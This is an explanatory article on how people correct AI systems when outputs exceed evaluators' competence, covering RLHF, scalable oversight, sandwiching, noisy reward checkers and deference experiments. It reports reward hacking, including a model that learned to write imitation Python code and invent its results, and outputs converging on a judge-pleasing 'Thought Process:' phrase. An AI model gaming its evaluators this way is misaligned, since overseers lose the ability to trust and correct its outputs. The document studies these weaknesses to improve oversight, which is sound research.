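# Human correction of AI when outputs exceed the evaluators' competence

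## How people correct AI systems, and which step fails

People correct an AI system by examining its output, judging whether it is good, and acting on that judgment. They may reject the output, retrain the system, roll it back to an earlier version or stop it altogether. For example, a programmer may reject a machine-written patch, and a company may restore the old version of its chatbot after complaints about the new one. Developers also correct a language model during training, when they use large numbers of human judgments to shape it before release.

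The *evaluator* is the person who judges the output, or often a second AI model standing in for that person. The *ground truth* is whether the output is actually good, according to a better source than the evaluator, such as an answer key, a specialist or a pass/fail test. A *judgement gap* occurs when an evaluator can see the whole output and is free to reject it, but cannot tell whether it is good. Correction then fails at the judging step, while the seeing and acting steps still work as usual.

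### Training on human verdicts

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simple early example of this feedback loop, in which OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. An algorithm inferred a scoring rule that would explain these choices, and the robot practised against that rule. The algorithm then selected the pairs of clips it was least certain about for the person to judge. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. A handwritten scoring rule, which took the researchers two hours to write, produced a clumsier flip. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that in some cases half an hour of feedback from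 a non-expert was enough.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's ability to recognise good behaviour that is hard to define, such as a backflip. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains how the method works for language models. Developers first show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a separate *reward model* to predict these judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model to maximise the average of r̂(x), the reward model's score for an output x, plus a term that typically keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

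The reward model learns from evaluators' approval rather than from the ground truth, so its scores reflect what looks good to them, even when that differs from what is good. This matters less as long as people can at least rank the answers they see. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct. Both answers can be wrong, and the model can still learn from a sound choice between them. Lambert also notes that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. In fields such as mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, developers can reward correct answers directly. They still rely heavily on human judgments for qualities that no program can score, and there, as OpenAI cautioned in 2017, the result is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks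 right.

### Why so much rests on recognising errors

The case for relying on correction responds to an older worry that an AI's goals are hard to specify in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity of value* argues that an AI built to do the right thing with no further human input would need goals containing a very large amount of information. He imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny algorithms receiving high rewards. After some explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a person living in a simulation. The person explaining rejects each proposal because it lacks something people want but had not thought to mention. Yudkowsky adds that a description with 95% of the detail might deliver none of the value if it omits that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy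 the result.

One reply is that nobody has to write the full description. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that developers should aim for a system that helps them find out whether they built the right AI and fix it if they did not. Such a system could start from a rough idea of what people want, since even a rough idea includes wanting the off button to work and not wanting to be lied to. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the middle, rather than along a balance beam. Yudkowsky grants part of this in his essay, where he lists error recovery among the things that complex values make necessary and adds that the AI must accept the repair.

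Correction starts when someone notices a problem. In the happiness dialogue, the person rejects the wire in the brain because its flaw is obvious. If the machine had proposed something whose flaw only a neuroscientist would recognise, the person might well have accepted it, and the corrections would have ended there. Christiano's list of what a correctable system should do includes keeping people informed about its behaviour, so the system supplies part of what the evaluator needs to recognise a problem. But the system's explanations are also outputs, and people have to judge whether they are helpful or misleading.

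### Skill, time, access and power

Suppose a small firm orders a Japanese translation of a contract. If the translator sends it directly to the other side, nobody at the firm sees it. If a bilingual colleague gets the eighty pages ten minutes before the signing, she could find the errors but has no time to look. If an intern who reads Japanese spots a wrong clause and the director signs anyway, the intern judged correctly but had no power to act. These failures differ from the judgement gap, in which a manager has the full text, a free week and the authority to send it back, but can't judge the translation because he doesn't read Japanese.

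A copy of the text, another day or a veto would each have fixed one of the other failures, but none would help the manager. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes his problem formally. It represents an evaluator by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members the evaluator cannot tell apart. The evaluator must therefore respond the same way to everything in a group. If a sound translation and a ruinous one fall into the same group for the manager, he approves both or rejects both, and his verdict does not show which one he has, however careful or honest he is. He can still count the clauses and compare the figures, which separates some bad translations from the good ones. Most judgement gaps are partial in this way.

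Casper and colleagues draw similar lines for RLHF. They call mistakes from haste or inattention tractable, meaning that better-run feedback could reduce them, and they say the same of mistakes caused by an incomplete view. For example, a robot hand appeared to grasp an object because it had moved between the object and the camera. The evaluators knew what grasping looks like but lacked depth information. OpenAI, which reported such a case in 2017, dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the picture. By contrast, Casper and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that people judge difficult tasks badly even with perfect information and extended time. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors.

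Real cases often mix lack of skill with lack of time. The manager could learn Japanese in a few years, and a competent programmer could come to understand an unfamiliar code base in a few weeks, so what looks like missing skill is partly a matter of hours nobody will pay for. Even the research field's name covers both. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how weaker evaluators might supervise stronger systems, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets two definitions of it side by side. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues meant making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight, which is mainly a shortage of hours. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. (*Comprehension Audits* adds that it knows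 of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.)

Reviewers of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can lack both time and expertise. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervision falls behind when an agent works faster than anyone can review, and separately when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, because of both the rate of those errors and their pattern. It recommends supervising the agent while it runs. That gives the reviewer more to see and an earlier chance to step in, but a reviewer who could not judge the finished work may not be able to judge the steps either. If a study reports poor reviewing but the same people did better with more time, at least part of the failure was due to haste.

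### Who or what can check an answer

Whether a gap opens depends on the task as well as on the evaluator. Anyone who knows the rules can check a filled-in sudoku, however long it took to fill in. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses it as his plainest case of a task far easier to check than to do, and adds a large website, which takes engineers years to build and which any layperson can try out. (The layperson will see that the pages load. A security hole is another matter.)

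Only experts can judge some other outputs. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) observes that non-specialists label simple images well but cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. Experts can provide the ground truth for such tasks, but hiring them is expensive.

Even experts have to wait before they can judge a further group of outputs. Wei's example is a new diet. Someone can propose one in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it benefits people in general. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* mentions a document on company culture, which is hard to judge on reading but might show its worth later in the firm's profits. Science has often worked like this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI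 Security Institute, recalls that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium through which light supposedly travelled. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, so later evidence and theory did correct the experts' mistake, but decades late. Bowkis and colleagues think this mechanism works less well in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

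Finally, nobody knows how to settle some questions, or at least how to settle them safely. Bowkis and colleagues ask whether a very advanced AI would behave well once it was in a position to do serious harm. Researchers cannot put it in that position to find out. They can run tests that bear on the question indirectly, but then somebody has to judge how much those tests show, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

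These kinds of checking do not correspond to how precisely a task is defined. Bowkis and colleagues separate *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, which do not. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the exact rule, yet people are good at it. A mathematical proof is crisp, but most people cannot follow one. How hard a task is to check can also change. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of automatic tests saves a reviewer much tedious reading of code.

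People disagree about how many tasks are easy to check. Lambert says one of the core intuitions behind RLHF is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Wei agrees for many tasks but lists exceptions. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own. A reader commenting on the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Both sides have good examples, but counting them would not settle much, because what matters is which kind of task people give to AI. Wei also argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, the tasks where human judgments matter most will tend to be the ones that are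 hard to check.

### The measurement problem

To report that evaluators approved wrong answers, a researcher has to recognize errors that the evaluators missed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this makes it hard to verify that a scalable oversight method has worked, because the tasks that call for such oversight are, by definition, ones that people struggle to evaluate.

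Bowman and colleagues avoid this problem by studying tasks on which specialists still know the answer. Non-experts supervise the AI without the specialists' help, and the specialists mark the result only at the end. This arrangement, known as *sandwiching*, lets the researchers find mistakes without waiting for them to cause harm in the real world.

Leike acknowledged in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that expert grading will stop being enough once there are no better experts to hire. Testing an output by running it is not always acceptable either, because carrying out an agent's plan to see whether it harms people could harm them. Leike suggests that researchers take an output of unknown quality and deliberately add a flaw. The altered version is very probably worse than the original, so they know how an evaluator should rank the two without knowing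 how good the original was. He concedes that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

Agreement among evaluators is a poor substitute for ground truth. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* points out that two language models may both find a response balanced when a specialist would not. Specialists have blind spots too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* concludes that no evaluator, human or machine, is a final authority. What an experiment treats as ground truth is therefore usually the best verdict anyone could get.

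The evidence is lopsided because a misjudgement is documented only if somebody eventually recognises it. If nobody could check a system's outputs, there would be no such record. In July 2024 Leike thought that people reading chatbot answers could usually tell whether the answers were good. Two years later Bowkis and colleagues still describe many of the errors in AI research output as relatively easy to catch, but warn that they could become harder to catch as the tasks get harder. Studies of evaluators who can still partly check the work can show how judgement weakens as a task moves beyond their competence, but any claim about what happens when nobody can check is an extrapolation from those studies. *Foundational Challenges* raises the question of how to respond when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving. An overseer who could not check the work would have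 no independent way to tell whether the fault lay in the system or in her own understanding of the task.

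## How much a flawed judgement can still correct

An evaluator who often makes mistakes can still move a system towards better outputs, as long as she approves a larger share of good outputs than of bad ones. The *true approval rate*, t, is the share of good outputs she approves, and the *false approval rate*, f, is the share of bad outputs she approves. If the system earns a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 for each rejection, good outputs earn t on average and bad outputs earn f, a difference of t − f.

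A perfect evaluator has a t − f of 1. Someone who approves nine outputs in ten without reading them has t = 0.9 and f = 0.9, so good and bad work are approved equally often. Overall accuracy can hide this. If 90% of the outputs are good, an evaluator who approves everything is right 90% of the time, but her t − f is still zero.

### How many verdicts it takes

When t − f is small, the luck of individual verdicts can drown it out. Imagine collecting n verdicts on good outputs and n on bad ones, then comparing the two approval rates. On average they differ by t − f, and the variance of that difference (how much it moves around by chance) is [t(1 − t) + f(1 − f)] / n. For the difference to stand z standard deviations clear of zero, the number of verdicts of each kind has to be roughly

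n ≈ z² × [t(1 − t) + f(1 − f)] / (t − f)²

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the fraction is 0.25 / 0.49, or about 0.51. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.8, it is 0.25 / 0.01, or 25, so the second evaluator needs 49 times as many verdicts. At three standard deviations, that is 225 verdicts of each kind instead of about 5. Both evaluators recognise good work equally well, so the second needs more verdicts only because of approving bad work more often.

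The same dilution occurs when a company compares two versions of a model. If the new version produces ten percentage points more good outputs, approval rises by seven points when f is 0.2 and by one point when f is 0.8. A one-point rise is easy to miss or attribute to chance.

### How much one verdict is worth

Another way to measure a verdict is by the information in it. Take an evaluator who errs with the same probability e in both directions, so that t = 1 − e and f = e, and suppose good and bad outputs are equally common. Before she speaks, the question "is this output good?" is as open as a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Her verdict leaves H(e) bits of it unresolved, where H is the binary entropy:

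H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Each verdict therefore supplies 1 − H(e) bits, which is 0.53 bits at an error rate of e = 0.1, 0.19 at e = 0.25 and 0.03 at e = 0.4. An evaluator who is wrong 40% of the time would need to give about 18 verdicts to supply as much information as one verdict from someone who is wrong 10% of the time.

At an error rate of e = 0.5, a verdict gives no information about whether an output is good, because half of the approved outputs are good and so are half of the rejected ones. Combining many such verdicts does not help.

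When e is above 0.5, the formula gives positive values again, because an evaluator who is wrong 60% of the time is as informative as one who is right 60% of the time. But her verdicts help only if someone knows she is usually wrong and reverses them. A training process that follows them as given will reward bad outputs more often than good ones (t − f is −0.2 in this example), and collecting more verdicts makes it more certain that training will worsen the system. Finding out that e is above 0.5 requires some ground truth, which people facing a judgement gap may not have.

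### When the errors are random

These calculations treat the evaluator's mistakes as *random error*, meaning that chance alone decides which bad outputs she approves and which good ones she rejects. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys what a learning algorithm can do when some of its training labels are wrong. If every label has the same probability η of being wrong, a rule whose true error rate is r will disagree with the labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. With η = 0.4, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 42% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong 30% of the time disagrees with 46%. The gap is smaller, but the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, and on average this holds for any η below one half. Learning from noisier labels takes more data, and the amount grows with 1/(1 − 2η). For an evaluator who is as likely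 to approve a bad output as to reject a good one, 1 − 2η equals t − f.

If t and f are known, it's even possible to undo the errors on average. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a correction for mislabelled data that divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is again t − f. For an evaluator with t = 0.9 and f = 0.8, the same correction would count each approval as +2 and each rejection as −8. Good outputs then average 1 and bad outputs average 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. Individual scores vary much more, though, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of verdicts needed.

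Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply similar reasoning to language models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code. They model the average course of training, leaving out random variation between samples. If t − f is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero. If t − f is zero, the share drifts, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. As long as t − f is positive, errors slow learning without changing the end result, so a checker with a t − f of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The analysis assumes that the model already produces a good answer occasionally, because training can only make existing behaviour more common. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems and added random errors to the checker, the model switched from improving to getting worse at about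 the predicted value of t − f.

Other experiments also find a good deal of tolerance. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of unreliable checkers. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions and a model still climbed from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. (Even very weak evaluators can be useful: Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that feedback from a tiny language model could match human feedback.)

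Some of this tolerance may be less impressive than it looks. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected 5% of good answers and wrongly approved 5% of bad ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. But when both rates were 50%, which makes the checker's verdicts on correctness no better than chance, the peak was still 0.781. Most of the score must have come from something else, such as what the model could already do, and the checker added at most about a tenth of a point. These scores are also mostly the peaks of single runs.

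Random error can also do more than slow training. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama model whose performance collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong, although t − f was still 0.4. In the Python experiments of Rad and colleagues, models trained with a t − f of 0.3 finished at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals, compared with 20.8 with an error-free checker. More training might have closed the gap, but real projects have limited budgets. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false approvals do more harm than false rejections at the same t − f. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns against drawing a general rule from its own comparisons of this kind, because swapping the two error rates also changes the checker's overall accuracy unless good and bad answers are equally common.

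### When the errors follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random error from *systematic error*, which depends on features of the question or output. For example, a checker might approve any wrong answer that contains a certain word. Random error leaves f unchanged throughout training, but systematic error can raise it, because the model can learn to produce the kind of bad output that gets approved.

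Suppose an evaluator approves 70% of correct outputs, 10% of plainly wrong ones and 80% of persuasive wrong ones. If a tenth of the wrong outputs are persuasive, the approval rate for wrong outputs is f = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. The approval rate for correct outputs, t, is 0.7, so t − f is 0.53, which looks sound. But the evaluator approves persuasive wrong outputs more often than correct ones. As training on approval increases their share of the wrong outputs, f approaches 0.8 and t − f approaches −0.1.

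In a simple model of how training might unfold, half of the outputs are correct at the start. Each round multiplies the shares of correct and incorrect outputs by their respective approval rates, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Approved | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 44% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 65% | 0.27 |
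| 2 | 87% | 2% | 11% | 70% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | under 1% | 28% | 73% | −0.10 |
| 18 | 47% | under 1% | 53% | 75% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 15% | under 1% | 85% | 78% | −0.10 |

At first the evaluator removes nearly all the plainly wrong outputs, and the share of correct ones rises from 50% to 87%. After that the only mistakes left are ones she prefers to correct outputs, and by round 18 the system is worse than it was before training. Her approval rate rises throughout. Anyone who measured her t and f at the start, or watched only her approvals, would have had no warning. Real training is messier than this table, but Rad and colleagues also compare it to natural selection, in which kinds of answer that score above average become more common.

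The reassuring theory of random error doesn't cover this evaluator. Diochnos describes a more realistic version, Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary because some examples are harder to label, but must stay below one half on every example. This evaluator's error rate is 30% on correct outputs and 10% on plainly wrong ones, but 80% on persuasive wrong ones. The theory also assumes that the examples keep coming from the same source, but the outputs people judge change as the model is trained.

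Another result in the same survey shows how much this matters. Suppose an adversary controls a randomly chosen share of the training examples. If he can change only their labels, learning is no harder than with random errors at the same rate. If he can also replace the examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once his share reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the data. These are worst-case results, and a model in training is not an adversary, but the model does supply the examples.

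*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies the general problem of optimising an imperfect measure. It counts a measure as a reasonable stand-in for the true goal if the two correlate under the *base policy*, which is the system's behaviour before optimisation. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimising the stand-in then leaves the system doing worse on the true goal than the base policy did. The persuasive outputs fit this definition, because approval and correctness start with a correlation of about 0.53 and the system still ends up less correct than it started. Laidlaw and colleagues also found reward hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-sugar regulation, and in RLHF.

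Their remedy is to penalise the system for moving away from the base policy. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, the score on the stand-in gives a lower bound on the true improvement. In the table, a well-chosen penalty would keep the system somewhere near round 2. But a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty, so choosing the penalty well requires some idea of how closely approval tracks the truth.

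### What happened in training runs

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of a checker's systematic errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always available. The checker approved every correct answer, but also any wrong answer containing a chosen word. With an accurate checker, a model reached 85.6% correct, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. With the flawed checker, accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python". The model trained with "python" had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up the program's result.

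Rewarding answers that began with "Certainly" did limited damage because most of them contained proper working, whereas answers with imitation code were usually wrong. Harmful patterns that were rare at the start often died out before the model could learn them. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so t stayed at 1 and t − f could not go below zero. Performance still collapsed, so a positive t − f does not rule out collapse when errors are systematic.

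Counting errors in advance did not help much either. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced strictly fewer errors than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low. False rejections were much less harmful. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, as one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

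Errors that nobody planted can have similar effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to approve answers opening with a stock phrase about reasoning. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of that model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". They also cite a checker, tested outside training, that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 just because the outputs came from a better model. Accuracy measured before training can therefore overstate the signal available during it, although Gupta and Joshi note that there is still little direct evidence from training for naturally occurring errors.

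A persistent error does not always do this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a widely used set of programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the model's training score by about eight points, but its performance on new problems barely changed, and the wrongly approved programs did not multiply over 800 training steps. The tests were weak on particular tasks, and the model apparently found no general trick for exploiting them. Gupta and Joshi therefore put more weight on whether a model can find and repeat an error than on how often the error occurs.

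All of these checkers are automatic, and the experiments are mostly about mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from Alibaba's Qwen family. A person who saw "Thought Process:" a hundred times would stop approving it, but she is less likely to notice a kind of persuasive mistake she cannot recognise. A reward model trained to predict her verdicts will then give that mistake high scores thousands of times without further input from her. An experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) suggests that human evaluators can be misled in this way.

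### Evaluators who cannot see and evaluators who cannot judge

Much of the formal work on misleading feedback concerns people who see only part of what an AI does, as with the robot hand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) treats the judgement gap as a separate case. Its example is an evaluator who can read the whole of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but cannot check whether the proof is correct.

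Lang and Forré describe an output by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the proof is correct". Its true value is the sum, over all features, of how far each one is present times how much the evaluator cares about it. Her feedback follows the same formula, but uses how far she *believes* each feature is present. Her beliefs can be wrong because the camera hid something or because she can't follow the argument. The formula covers both cases, and in both, training on her feedback rewards whatever makes her believe that the output is good.

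The approval rate can rise without the outputs getting better. It equals the share of outputs that are good, plus the share that the evaluator wrongly approves, minus the share that she wrongly rejects. If approval rises by twenty percentage points while the share of good outputs stays the same, the increase must come from more wrong approvals, fewer wrong rejections, or both. Fewer wrong rejections would be welcome, but the approval rate cannot show which change happened.

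Lang and Forré propose working out what the evaluator believed had happened and treating her feedback as a judgement of that. If she approved the robot because she thought it had grasped the ball, her approval is good evidence that she wants the ball grasped. Under certain conditions, this method recovers what she values even though her beliefs about the robot were wrong.

In the proof example, the same method would show only that the evaluator wants correct proofs, which was already clear. Training would still need a way to tell which proofs are correct. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model's internal representations might supply features that do this, but the proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it. Developers would then have to check whether the proofs the model represents as "correct" are in fact correct, including those the evaluator cannot check.

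## Non-experts supervising a model that knows more

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name describes the position of the model, which knows more about the task than the non-experts who supervise it but less than the experts who mark the result.

Bowman and colleagues explain the idea with an example from Cotra. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also a lot of outdated research and amateur advice from social media. People with no medical training try to get the model to give only sound advice. They are allowed to question or retrain it, but not to ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. They might, for instance, accept only answers that stay the same however they word the question. Once these non-experts are satisfied, doctors compare the result with what the model does under careful supervision by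 doctors.

If the non-experts fall short, the researchers use the doctors' marks to change the method and try again. The non-experts have to decide without those marks when the model is good enough. Nobody could supply such marks for a model that outperformed every doctor, so a method would help there only if non-experts could apply it correctly the first time and have good reason to believe they had.

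### An early test with a chatbot

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with one of Anthropic's chatbots. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Half the participants worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, and the others on QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. The model received the whole story.

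Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, by weighted vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
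| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone at its best, and 18 to 28 points higher than people working without it.

These figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten but excluded one on each task, because those two beat the model without help (scoring 84% and 89%) and so were not really non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be available to someone facing a real judgement gap. They seem to have learned little from this, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

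According to their notes, the participants came to trust the model's facts on MMLU more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and cleared its memory between questions to see whether it would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they checked the model's claims by asking it for quotations from the story.

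The model's help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the 100 questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

### How far deference can go

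The participants may have done well because they were good at cross-examining the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler strategy that would have produced some of the same gain: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. Accepting an answer because the model is usually right, without checking that particular answer, is called *deference*.

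Recchia and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. In *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a wider difference (3.61 against 5.80) in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

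One would expect shorter conversations if people mostly answered from their own knowledge or accepted the model's first reply. But a hard question could also cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer, even for someone who questioned the model skilfully. Recchia and colleagues can't rule that out from the transcripts, and they claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the improvement.

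A rough calculation suggests that people could get nearly all of their improvement on MMLU by taking the model's answer whenever they don't know their own. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. People alone scored 57.2%, which makes k about 0.43. If they answered those questions themselves and took the model's answer on the others, and the model was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Their actual score with the model was 75%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does just as well on the questions people can't answer as on the ones they can, but hard questions are often hard for both. Still, people could score about this well without being good at catching the model's mistakes.

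This strategy improves on the model only where the person knows something the model doesn't. Suppose a later model knows everything she knows and much more, and answers 90% of the questions correctly. She agrees with it on the questions she can answer and accepts its answers on the rest. Together they score 90%, the same as the model alone. Because she has approved all of its mistakes along with its correct answers, her verdicts provide no information for correcting it.

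Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. The stories were unfamiliar, so participants could answer little from memory. The same rough calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, against an actual score of 77%, and even 72% is generous because participants who spent time reading had less time to ask the model. Something other than deference must have helped, and finding and checking quotations is a likely explanation. But with another half an hour, participants could have read the story and judged the answer themselves, so QuALITY mainly shows that a model can save a competent evaluator time.

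The votes in the table also fit this explanation. Without the model, pooling four people's MMLU answers added nine percentage points, because different people knew different things. With the model, it added less than three. If people had adopted the model's mistakes, they would be making the same ones, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share. On QuALITY, where people could check the text, pooling added nine points with the model and one without. Four people per task is too few to prove this, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a bigger panel will make up for weak individual judgements.

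### Deference as the score to beat

Researchers need to compare a method of supervision with what people would score by agreeing with the model every time. Many experiments have made this comparison too easy. In a common design called *consultancy*, a model argues for one answer to a two-choice question, and researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time, so always agreeing with it scores 50%. This helps test whether people can resist a bad argument, but a real model is usually right and its users know it, which makes agreeing with it much more tempting.

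In *open consultancy*, by contrast, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method of scalable oversight had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. They also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI by itself, and when the people were better, adding the AI helped. (The review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.)

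Recchia and colleagues designed a preliminary experiment so that participants would have little knowledge of their own to add. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four difficult two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 as they liked but could not search the web, and they spent about seven minutes on each question. The instructions included tips from the earlier experiment, such as clearing the model's memory and asking again.

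The model alone was right 75% of the time, and all participants had been told that it was right more often than wrong. Those who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. The half who also saw arguments written by the model for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Some of the supervision was successful, though these averages don't show it. Each participant had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right, so they sided with the model's original answer at most 62% of the time when it was wrong. When it was right, they sided with it about 82% of the time, judging from their overall score of 71%. The difference is about 20 percentage points, and these participants had started out at 55% accuracy,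 barely better than guessing.

Not all of the 72 conversations showed good judgement by the participants. In 20, the model changed its mind and supported the correct answer. In 12 others, the participant had learned nothing useful, had apparently clicked the opposite of what they meant, had looked the answer up against the rules or already knew it. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192 questions, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working on a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceives people.

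### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the main experiment the researchers gave people more time and independent sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a small version of the task. A few had worked or studied in medicine or law, but this made no significant difference to the results. Each participant answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The law and surgery questions came from existing materials, so the researchers reworded them to stop people finding the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine. Specialists confirmed the correct answers.

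For each question, participants first used a slider to estimate how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (36 of the 48, or 75%, were correct). They gave a second estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using an AI chatbot, and then gave a final estimate.

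One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. They differed only in that the first used *klaku* and the second *krixa*. GPT-4 chose the first, explaining that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* to scream. A non-expert can look up both words in an online dictionary but may still wonder whether some point of grammar matters more.

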